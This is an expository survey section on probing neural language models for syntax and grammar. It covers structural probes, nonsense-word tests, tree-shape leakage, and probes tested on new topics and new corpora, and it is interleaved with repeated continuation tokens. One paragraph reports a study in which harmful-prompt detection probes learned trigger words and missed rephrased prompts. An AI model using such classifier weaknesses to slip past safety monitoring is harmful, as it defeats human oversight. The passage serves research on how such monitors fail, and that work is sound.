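Word overlap and redundancy can work together. The word-count classifier could use *washed* only because *washed* also occurred in its training sentences. Removing that overlap as well would still leave the redundancy. Trained static vectors tend to be similar for verbs in the same tense, so a probe on their average could recognize *washed* as past even if the word was absent from its training sentences.

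Whether this is a flaw depends on the conclusion drawn from the probe. A probe that uses *washed* shows that the tense of the main verb can usually be guessed from the sentence vector, but not that the network has identified which verb is the main one.

Word order is often redundant too, since the words *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* are enough to guess who did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, removed this cue by swapping subjects and objects, as in "The onion chopped the chef". The original and swapped sentences contain the same words, so a probe can tell the roles of *onion* apart only if the vector for *onion* reflects the order.

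Their probes, trained on ordinary sentences, classified the nouns in both versions accurately from BERT's higher layers. To check whether a noun's approximate position was enough for the probes to classify it, the team also trained and tested probes on sentences in which each word had moved by at most two places. Those probes did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles.

### Sentences balanced by design

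Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues generated whole datasets on this principle for *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018). In one task, the probe received a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and had to decide whether the noun named the one performing the action. The sentences included actives, passives and relative clauses, so neither word choice nor word order gave the answer. The other task was to decide whether a verb was negated, with adverbs separating *not* from the verb.

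The nouns and verbs in question came from only 14 base words, all of which occurred in both training and test. This overlap did little harm because no single word predicted the label. For example, *professor* could be the helper or the person helped. The team also kept some noun–verb combinations out of training, as well as some adverbs in the negation task.

An average of word vectors served as a check on the balance, scoring 51.3 percent on roles and 50.9 percent on negation, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It scored 55.0 percent on a word-order task, well below Adi and colleagues' result on natural sentences.

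Three of the four trained encoders scored between 62 and 64 percent on roles, and the other scored 50.1 percent. They scored between 75 and 99 percent on negation. The researchers suspected that the encoders simply linked *not* to the next verb, so even these sentences may have allowed a shortcut.

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" to probe one word's vector for properties of another. When testing for the subject's number, they put every verb in the past tense, because *questioned* is the same after *lawyer* and *lawyers*. Probes on static vectors of the surrounding words scored at chance. Probes on contextual vectors often identified number almost perfectly, but they were less accurate when they had to identify the neighboring word from among 30.

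Klafka and Ettinger took this as a sign that the vectors encode general features of neighbors more strongly than their identities, which would count against the context-only hypothesis. The comparison is uneven, though, since choosing among 30 words is harder than choosing between singular and plural. They also drew the target words for each task's 5,000 sentences from a set of 100, and did not report using different ones in training and test. A probe could therefore have recognized *lawyer* as the neighbor and applied the label "singular" that it had learned for that word in training. Their design removes the redundancy in Conneau and colleagues' tasks, but may reintroduce the overlap in target words between training and test that those tasks avoided.

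### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "These dogs like to jump" and the ungrammatical "These dogs likes to jump". Topic, length and most of the words are the same, so the probe can't use them to tell which sentence is grammatical. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed 25 models with such pairs, mainly from BLiMP, a collection of 67 English datasets that each test one grammatical contrast.

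Li and Kim used a very simple probe. It averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, then takes the direction from the ungrammatical average to the grammatical one. It classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the sentence's vector points in that direction. Before probing, they subtracted each token's average vector from the vectors of its occurrences to reduce the influence of word identity.

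For 40 of the datasets, they could also probe the word just before the error, *dogs* in the example. Nothing is ungrammatical at that point, so a probe that succeeded there would be using some other difference between the sentences. No probe succeeded there, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of that of probes trained on shuffled labels. All 25 models had successful probes at the error and at the end of the sentence.

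Li and Kim then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. At the final token, the share of successful combinations of training and test datasets ranged from 8 percent for the smallest Pythia model to 94 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out combinations from the same area of grammar lowered this share by only about 2 points on average. Accuracy was slightly higher when the datasets had more words in common. Training on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones lowered a model's average accuracy by at most 3.2 points, so the probes weren't just detecting improbable text.

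This is strong evidence for a general signal of grammaticality, though not for a very accurate one. In five of the best models, successful probes on English averaged only 66.6 percent accuracy.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trains a probe on ordinary sentences and damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. It uses minimal pairs only for testing, so the probe can't learn the sentence patterns of the test collection. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 88 percent of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75 percent for the model's own probabilities. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the probe did worse than the probabilities, as expected if it mainly detects grammar.

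Minimal pairs lose much of their value if the word that differs always indicates the label. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is to leave in the first sentence, and John in the second. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best linear probe identified the right person every time, while the model's own answers were right 79 percent of the time.

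But *promised* always goes with John's role and *told* with Mary's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the verb. Holding out one sentence at a time doesn't prevent this if the training set has other sentences with the same verb. Holding out all sentences with a given verb, as Lu and colleagues also did, is a stricter test. With agreement, a researcher can balance the pairs, because *likes* is correct after *dog* and incorrect after *dogs*.

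## Probes for syntax trees: nonsense words and repeated tree shapes

A probe for part of speech or number predicts one label at a time, but the grammar of a sentence is a tree of connected words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between a network's activations reproduce that tree. Researchers still use this structural probe to look for syntax in large language models. As with other probes, its test sentences share many words with its training sentences, and they can also repeat the shape of a training tree with entirely different words.

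### Turning a tree into distances

The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". *Store* comes right before *was* but is four links away from it in the tree, while *chef*, the subject, is one link away. The distances determine the tree, because two words are directly linked exactly when their distance is 1.

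The probe is a single matrix *B*, the same for every sentence. For two words with activations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, it predicts the distance

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²,

which is the squared length of their difference after multiplication by *B*. Training adjusts *B* to minimize the average error. For a sentence of *n* words with tree distances *d*(*i*, *j*), the error is

(1/*n*²) Σ |*d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²|,

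summed over all pairs of words.

In the sentence "She fed the dog", *she* and *dog* attach to *fed*, and *the* attaches to *dog*. Suppose *B* sends *she* to the point (0, 0, 0), *fed* to (1, 0, 0), *dog* to (1, 1, 0) and *the* to (1, 1, 1). Each link is then a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Any tree can be laid out this way, given enough dimensions. Unsquared distances wouldn't work, because if three words attach to the same head, each pair of them would have to lie on directly opposite sides of it, which is impossible.

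Real activations fit less neatly. The table gives invented predictions for the same sentence.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| she – fed | 1 | 1.2 |
| fed – dog | 1 | 1.1 |
| the – dog | 1 | 0.8 |
| fed – the | 2 | 1.6 |
| she – dog | 2 | 2.3 |
| she – the | 3 | 2.7 |

The six errors add up to 1.5. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 16, so the sentence's error is about 0.19. To get a tree from the predictions, the researcher links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and skips any link that would close a loop. This gives *the – dog*, *fed – dog* and *she – fed*, which is the correct tree.

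If the prediction for *fed – the* had been 1.0, that link would have replaced *fed – dog*, and only two of the three links would have been correct. Hewitt and Manning's main score, the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of links that are correct. It does not depend on which word in a link is the head or on the type of grammatical relation.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. The table shows the UUAS in percent and the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. The last column shows how well a second probe, trained to predict each word's depth in the tree, identified the root.

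| Vectors or rule | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, static vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Static vectors averaged with their neighbors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Static vectors through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
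| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Static vectors did much worse than linking each word to the next, so word identity is of little use to this probe without word position. But word identity alone was enough to find the root more than half the time, presumably because roots are usually verbs. The untrained LSTM, which mixes words with their neighbors using random weights, did best among the baselines. ELMo's first layer has the same architecture and scored 17 points higher, so the difference must come from training. Hewitt and Manning didn't report results for an untrained BERT.

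They also limited the number of dimensions that *B* could use. Scores stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024. They concluded that both networks embed whole syntax trees in a small part of their activation space, and that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors.

The comparison with the untrained LSTM supports this, but syntax may not explain the whole margin. Trained vectors also reflect meaning, and *ate* and *soup* are likely to be linked in any sentence that contains both. The probe could have learned some of these pairings from its training data, since Ray Choudhury and Kalra's audit found that many word pairs repeat in this treebank.

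### Sentences made of invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed these clues by testing probes on nonsense. They named their test after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented words of the same grammatical form. One altered sentence begins "I povicated your briticists very much". The tree stays the same, and the endings and function words still indicate the grammar. They replaced a word only when one of their 1,361 invented word forms matched its grammatical form, so some real content words remained.

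They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes, both trained on ordinary sentences. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation. The perceptron probe computes distances in the same way, but its training rewards correct links rather than correct distances, and they scored it by UUAS.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. They still beat all the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of static vectors combined with word positions. With the structural probe, the results were worse:

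| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

BERT lost 53 percent of its lead in distance correlation over a baseline that ignores the words and gives all sentences of the same length the same tree. RoBERTa lost 77 percent of its lead. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041, and the baseline scored the same on both sets. This small drop halved BERT's lead because the lead was small to begin with. That may be the more troubling result, since a baseline that uses the same tree for every sentence of a given length came within 0.08 of BERT on ordinary English.

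Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning and that researchers should not cite earlier results as evidence that BERT encodes syntax, though they didn't conclude that it doesn't. They wrote that a fairer test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this.

The drop has at least three possible causes. The invented words have no meaning, the probe wasn't trained on them, and the network wasn't either, so its activations may be unusual in ways unrelated to syntax. The experiment can't separate these causes. The scores may also have been lowered because, when a model split a word into pieces, the probe received only the first piece's vector, and models split invented words more often than common ones. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece of *povicated* contains nothing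 about the *-ed*. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so their vectors for the first piece can include that information. This difference may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst.

Later work found smaller losses. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) created grammatical nonsense in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Dependency probes scored lower on this data too, but they kept most of their performance, which the team took as a sign that the probes learn syntax independently of meaning.

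### Different sentences with the same tree

Nonsense words remove familiar vocabulary but leave every tree unchanged, so a system might still do better on a test tree if it saw the same shape in training. The evidence on this comes from parsers, programs that learn from treebanks to produce a complete syntax tree for a sentence.

Søgaard (2020), in *Some Languages Seem Easier to Parse Because Their Treebanks Leak*, removed the words and relation labels from each tree and compared the remaining shapes. "It is hers." and "Yours drove responsibly." have the same shape, because in both one word has three dependents, counting the full stop. Søgaard then calculated the share of test trees whose shape also occurred in training. In the treebank with the most overlap, only 3 percent of the test trees had a shape not found in training.

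Søgaard then tried to predict the accuracy of the best parser for each treebank in a 2018 competition. The measure of success was explained variance on treebanks left out of the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Treebank size alone explained 0.014. Adding average sentence length raised this to 0.170, and adding shape overlap instead raised it to 0.228, the best result for any factor. Søgaard suggested testing parsers only on trees with new shapes. (Søgaard gives the sample as 45 languages, but the replication counts 33 treebanks in the same data.)

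### Why the parser result did not hold up

Søgaard also helped replicate the study. Anderson, Søgaard and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *Replicating and Extending "Because Their Treebanks Leak"*, reproduced the figure of 0.228 exactly, but found that it depended on how the treebanks happened to be divided for the test. The mean over ten random divisions was −0.004, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

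Short sentences were a bigger problem. A five-word sentence has only 9 possible tree shapes, so nearly all of them occur in any training set. A 21-word sentence has more than 35 million, so almost every test tree has a new shape. Across treebanks, the correlation between shape overlap and average sentence length was between −0.91 and −0.96. Once the team controlled for sentence length and treebank size, no significant correlation between overlap and parser accuracy remained in any of three sets of results, the largest covering 94 treebanks.

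Anderson and colleagues then controlled for both factors by using only 12-word sentences, from nine treebanks that had enough of them, and training a parser on 1,000 sentences from each. They tested it on several sets of 200 sentences, in which between about 60 and 90 percent of the trees had shapes that also appeared in the training data. The correlation between this overlap and accuracy was 0.82.

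This is the best evidence that shape overlap matters, but it isn't conclusive. Overlap varied largely because the treebanks differed, and a language whose 12-word sentences follow a few patterns may be easier to parse for other reasons. Test sets from the same treebank also share a parser and a language, so they aren't independent observations. A stronger experiment would vary the overlap within one treebank.

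Krasner, Wanner and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing*, pointed out that explained variance doesn't show the direction of an effect. In Søgaard's data the correlation was slightly negative, so treebanks with more familiar shapes tended to have lower accuracy. The paper concluded that Søgaard's claim holds only for zero-shot parsing, where the parser has no training data in the test language. Across 35 such treebanks, shape overlap and training size together explained 0.263 of the variance, but overlap was still negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.58).

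They found a positive correlation of about 0.6 when they compared smaller, labelled pieces of the trees, each made up of a word, its head and its dependents. This makes sense because the parsers they studied score pairs of words and then assemble a tree. When they removed every adjective attached to a subject from a German training set, the parser still produced about half of the expected number in the test set. It could apply what it had learned from adjectives elsewhere in the sentence.

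Krasner and colleagues also trained parsers on five other Germanic languages and tested them on Faroese. With equal amounts of data, training on trees whose shapes occurred in the Faroese test set gave worse results than training on other trees. Faroese sentences with shared shapes were easier to parse, whichever data the parser had trained on. Across the treebanks, sentences with shared shapes averaged 8.4 words and the others 21.6. The team argued that short, easy sentences are more likely to share a shape, and that sharing a shape doesn't make them easier to parse.

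### Tree shapes and structural probes

No one seems to have directly measured how shape overlap affects a structural probe. The parser results may not carry over, because the probe is much simpler. It calculates each distance from two activations, so it can use the shape of the whole sentence only if those activations contain it.

In the closest experiment, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on randomly generated trees instead of real ones, much as a control task replaces real labels (*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, 2020). The predicted distances correlated only very weakly with the random trees, even on the training sentences. For real syntax, the correlations on new sentences were above 0.8. They concluded that the probes don't memorize structures. The weak correlation with random trees may come from properties common to all trees. For example, if two words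 are each one link from a third, they must be two links from each other.

This is good evidence that the probe can't store an arbitrary tree for each sentence. But real trees are far from random, and the probe may still benefit from patterns that many of them share. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used such patterns to build a fixed tree for each sentence length. They counted how often each pair of positions was linked in training sentences of that length, then joined the most frequent links into a tree.

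They argued that undirected, unlabeled trees make this kind of shortcut easier. Five words in a given order can form 125 such trees (*n*ⁿ⁻² for *n* words). With directions and 36 possible relation labels, the number is just over a billion. Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), has since extended the structural probe by also predicting the type and direction of each link.

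### Structural probes of large language models

Structural probes of recent models find a good deal of syntax but score no higher than the original probes of BERT. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), 13 probes reached a UUAS of 56 to 67 percent at their best layers, and distance correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. These figures come from the English Web Treebank, which differs in text and annotation from the Penn Treebank used for BERT, so they don't show that newer models encode less syntax.

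Comparisons on identical data are safer. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) uses the probe to check a method for adding syntactic information to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The method raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers. The probe used the same Penn Treebank trees for all versions of each model, so differences in overlap can't explain the change.

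Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined which links the probes miss in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT Large. Accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart and as the link got deeper in the tree, but how predictable the words were hardly mattered. On simple generated sentences such as "The cat quickly and silently walks", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 points.

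The team suspected that the training data contributed to this. The data are strongly skewed toward links between adjacent words, which can bias a probe toward assuming that neighbors are linked. Every ordinary test set has the same skew, even if it repeats no sentence or tree shape from the training set. The team also noted that the models themselves may encode long links less faithfully, or in a way that a linear probe can't capture.

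In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored probes separately on 42 grammatical relations in five models, from BERT Base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did best on relations with set wording, such as multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses. In BERT, three factors explained about 74 percent of the variation in scores between relations: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words.

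They measured diversity with a version of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

*H* = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ Σᵧ *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how often word *x* is the head in a given relation, and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of words *x* and *y*, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give 1 bit if their similarity is 0, but 0.15 bits if it is 0.8. With the distance factors held constant, each extra bit lowered the share of links the probe recovered by about 8 percentage points.

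Vigneaux and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax. But overlap in the probing data could produce the same pattern. If a relation has only a few heads, or heads that resemble one another, the probe will be tested on words that are the same as or similar to those it trained on. Testing each relation on heads absent from training would help separate the two explanations. The team did suggest that some of the easiest relations may depend on recognizing short, fixed word sequences, because scores for these relations fell in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words.

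A high structural probe score is also weak evidence that a model handles grammar well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. Before probing, they subtracted each word's static vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word identity. They then compared the probes' scores on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP's minimal pairs with how often each model gave those sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts.

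Across the 32 models, no probe's score significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy in only one of the 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as *herself* with the person they refer to. The team was cautious even about that result, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

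They also checked whether the probe found individual links that should matter for a particular choice, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. For most models, these two results matched only about 40 to 60 percent of the time on three of four difficult test sets.

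## Testing probes on harder sentences, new topics and new corpora

A probe's training and test sentences usually come from the same collection, so both sets share its peculiarities, such as its topics or mostly short links between words. Researchers can instead make the two sets differ in a known way. The probe should then stay accurate if it has found a general encoding of the property, but not if it relies on some peculiarity of its training data. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, which they called an extrapolation setting.

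### Easy examples for training, hard ones for testing

Kunz and Kuhlmann probed every layer of BERT Base with a small MLP, using 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences from the English Web Treebank. One task was to predict a word's part of speech. The other, dependency labeling, was to predict the relation between a word and its head from their vectors. The table shows their six measures of hardness.

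| Measure | Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | both | under 17 words | over 29 words |
| Arc length | dependency labels | word next to its head | word more than four places from its head |
| Most frequent tag | part of speech | the word has its usual tag | it has another tag |
| Tag proportions | part of speech | the tag is common for this word | the tag is rare for it, or the word is new |
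| Speed of learning | both | probes learn the example early | probes learn it late or never |
| Loss | both | trained probes predict it well | trained probes predict it badly |

Any probe will score lower on a hard test set, so as a control in each experiment, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a second probe on all the training examples, easy and hard, and tested it on the same hard set. The difference between the two probes' scores shows how much the first one lost by training only on easy examples. Little of that difference comes from the smaller training set, since randomly removing half of the examples lowered accuracy by at most 1 point.

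Longer sentences barely affected part-of-speech probes. Those trained on short sentences usually scored 1 or 2 points below the control, and never more than 3 below. A 30-word sentence can't have the same tree shape as one of 16 or fewer words, so these probes can't have relied much on repeated tree shapes. But they may still have relied on neighboring-word cues, which work as well in long sentences as in short ones. Dependency labeling scores dropped more, to as much as 8 points below those on an ordinary test.

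Arc length made a much larger difference. A probe trained only on adjacent words labeled at most 46 percent of the long arcs correctly, whichever layer it used. Adding words two places from their heads to the training data raised the maximum to 62 percent, while the control reached 85 percent. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that this split gives no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge.

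That conclusion may be too strong, because the split also changes how often each label appears in the training data. In "She stayed while I lit the fire", *the* is next to its head, but *lit*, which heads an adverbial clause, is three places from its head, *stayed*. A probe trained on adjacent words gets many examples of determiners but too few adverbial clauses to learn that label. A fairer test would include only relations that are common at both distances.

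The most-frequent-tag split is the most direct test of memorization. For example, *saw* might appear only as a verb in training and only as a noun in testing, so memorization leads to wrong answers, as it did in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered test sets. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than on an ordinary test, compared with 11 to 35 points lower for the control. Early layers did worst, which Kunz and Kuhlmann took as a sign that probes rely heavily on word forms there and on more general information in higher layers.

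But this training set also encourages memorization. Every word in it has only one tag, so a lookup table could fit it perfectly. An ordinary training set also includes *saw* as a noun, so using the context can reduce the probe's training error.

The two measures based on learning were harder to interpret. The control did about as well on slowly learned examples as on ordinary ones, but the probe trained on quickly learned examples did very badly, probably because its training set lacked some patterns. Splitting by loss is close to circular because it fills the test set with examples that trained probes already get wrong.

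### New topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, changed the topic between training and test. They used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. For the same-topic test, they split the arguments at random. For the cross-topic test, they kept all arguments on certain topics out of the training set, and repeated this three times so that each topic was in the test set once. They kept the set sizes equal across the two tests.

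Their linear probes predicted dependency labels, parts of speech and named entity types, with labels from an automatic parser. A fourth probe predicted an argument's stance on its topic (for, against or neutral). The researchers then repeated the study on 51,284 tweets about five financial topics. The table shows how many F1 points the probes lost on new topics, averaged over eight models.

| Property | Arguments | Tweets |
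|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Part of speech | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Named entity | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Stance | 11.0 | 9.5 |

Part-of-speech accuracy hardly fell on new topics, but a new topic replaces only a small part of the vocabulary. The share of test words that were absent from training rose from 14 to 19 percent, and probes scored about 15 points lower on such words. That five-point increase should therefore lower accuracy by roughly 0.75 points, which is close to the observed drop. A probe that had memorized the part of speech of every common word would do almost as well on this test as one that relied on a general encoding.

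Names depend more on the topic, and stance depends on it most, since the words that signal support for gun control differ from those that signal support for nuclear energy. Unseen words also reduce probe performance slightly more in the same-topic test than in the cross-topic test. Waldis and colleagues explain that a word missing from training despite a shared topic tends to be rare, so word frequency affects this comparison too.

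The average loss over the four tasks varied between models, but not consistently:

| Model | Arguments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| BART | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| BERT | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| DeBERTa | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| RoBERTa | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| ELECTRA | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| GloVe (static vectors) | 3.5 | 4.0 |

ELECTRA held up best on both datasets, losing the least on arguments and gaining slightly on tweets. ALBERT was in the middle on arguments and had the largest loss on tweets. Waldis and colleagues suggest that varied training objectives and certain architectures make a model's vectors more robust. But these models differ in many ways, and the researchers don't claim a clear causal relationship.

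Larger models tended to lose more on new topics. The 12-billion-weight Pythia lost 8.8 points on average, but a version pretrained on deduplicated text lost only 6.2. This comparison is cleaner because the two versions have the same architecture. But most of the improvement came from stance, and the loss on named entities grew from 6.8 to 8.7 points.

The researchers also tried removing topic information from the vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict how specific each word was to one topic, then removed the directions it used. This narrowed the gap between same-topic and cross-topic scores for the models that relied most on such information, including RoBERTa and GloVe, but it also made their probes less accurate, with GloVe losing up to 34.6 points on parts of speech. Because the gap can shrink when same-topic scores fall, a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a probe works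 better across topics.

### New corpora

A new corpus can change the topic, the writers, the language and the annotators at once. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven models for the proficiency of language learners. They used 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They merged the top two levels, leaving five.

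They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*(*i*, *j*) / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*(*i*, *j*).

Here *O*(*i*, *j*) is the share of texts with human grade *i* and predicted grade *j*, and *E*(*i*, *j*) is the share expected if someone shuffled the predictions among the texts. Squaring makes an error of two levels count four times as much as an error of one. If the average squared error is 1 and shuffling would raise it to 2.5, kappa is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

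When training and test texts came from the same mix of corpora, the mean kappa over all probes was 0.587. It fell to 0.379 when one whole corpus was held out for testing. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 and 0.336 in the same two tests, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe could get close to the right grade in these corpora without measuring proficiency. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at level A2 or B1, so recognizing Italian was enough to narrow down the grade. In another corpus, every writer was a French speaker answering the same English essay question, and nearly all were at B1 or above. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan concluded that the probes had learned such features of the corpora.

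Some of the drop may come from the measure. Kappa is lower for the same errors when the grades cover a narrower range, and the first test mixed corpora while the second used one at a time. A probe with an average squared error of 0.5 and predictions distributed like the human grades would score 0.79 on all the texts together but only 0.23 on the Italian ones. This can't easily explain why the probes' lead over the baseline shrank, because a narrower range widens the gap in kappa between two sets of errors.

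Grading also differed between corpora. Some used the average of three raters' scores, one used the course a learner was attending, and another converted a crowd-sourced ranking into levels. Even a perfect encoding of proficiency would not match some of these grades.

In-corpus scores were also a poor predictor of which model would do best on a new corpus. An MLP on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model had the highest in-corpus score, 0.740, but scored 0.473 on held-out corpora. A linear regression on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored only 0.640 in-corpus but had the best held-out score, 0.520.

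The same fault occurs outside linguistics. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on the datasets used to train them, but caught at most 43 percent of the prompts in two new harmful collections. Further tests showed that they had learned trigger words and a style of instruction. When the team replaced the harmful content but kept the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts. They flagged far fewer after the team rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

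### Probes that held up on new data

Some probes still score well on a new corpus. Li and Kim, whose grammaticality probes transferred between BLiMP datasets, also trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP, which other researchers had built separately. The probes succeeded on 94 percent of BLiMP's 67 datasets with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but on only 13 percent with the smallest Pythia.

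Similarity between training and test data still helped in the transfer experiments within BLiMP. When both datasets came from the same area of grammar, accuracy was about 14 points higher at the error and 7 points higher at the end of the sentence. After Li and Kim statistically removed the effects of shared words and similar sentence lengths, accuracy remained well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

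The probes were also tested on differences unrelated to grammar, such as whether a statement is true or an event plausible. Only 11 percent of those combinations of training and test datasets succeeded, compared with 56 percent when both datasets were about grammar. The probes therefore don't succeed on new grammatical errors simply by detecting that a sentence is odd in some way.

Testing a probe in a new language removes nearly all the words shared with its training data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports how well its English-trained probes worked in six other languages. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83 percent of the time in Swedish and 67 percent in Chinese. Ranking by the model's own probabilities gave 66 percent in Swedish and 58 percent in Chinese. The English probe can't have memorized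 Chinese words, so the vectors must have something in common across the two languages. The Chinese score is modest, though, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

### What a drop proves

A large drop shows that what the probe learned doesn't work on the new data, but not that the network lacks the property. The new vectors may lack the property or encode it differently, or the probe may have learned a cue that happened to occur with the property in its training data.

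In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect grammatical number in BERT's representations of nouns and of verbs, and both were almost perfectly accurate. The team then removed the directions the probes used and tested whether BERT could still choose between *goes* and *go*. They found that BERT relies on separate parts of its activation space for grammatical number in nouns and in verbs.

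A probe trained on nouns could therefore fail on verbs even though the grammatical number of nearly every verb is easy to read. A probe trained on both did well because one linear probe can combine the two directions, so an ordinary mixed dataset would not reveal that there are two encodings.

Training another probe on the new data helps to separate these explanations. If it also fails, the property may be absent, or at least hard for that kind of probe to detect. If it succeeds without just memorizing, the vectors contain usable information about the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann's control did something like this for long arcs. It labeled up to 85 percent of them correctly, so a complete lack of information about such relations in BERT's vectors can't explain why the probe trained on adjacent words got only 46 percent right.

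Even if a second probe succeeds, the researcher still can't tell whether the property is encoded differently or the cue has changed. To find out, the researcher has to remove the correlation between the cue and the property. Wang and colleagues did this by rewriting prompts, and a study of proficiency could do it by using the same mix of levels for every language. This works only for cues the researcher has thought of, and correlated features can also bias what probes appear to find.

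Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that a probe may fail simply because it relied on other features. They argue that false positives are currently the greater danger, since probes can learn a task even from random word vectors. That is a good reason to require harder tests before claiming that a network encodes a property, but failure on such a test does not prove that the network lacks it.

### Familiar text from pretraining

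Text that is new to the probe may have been in the network's pretraining data, which complicates all of these tests. If a network produces better vectors for text it was pretrained on, switching to a corpus outside that data could lower a probe's score even when the probe has learned the right encoding.

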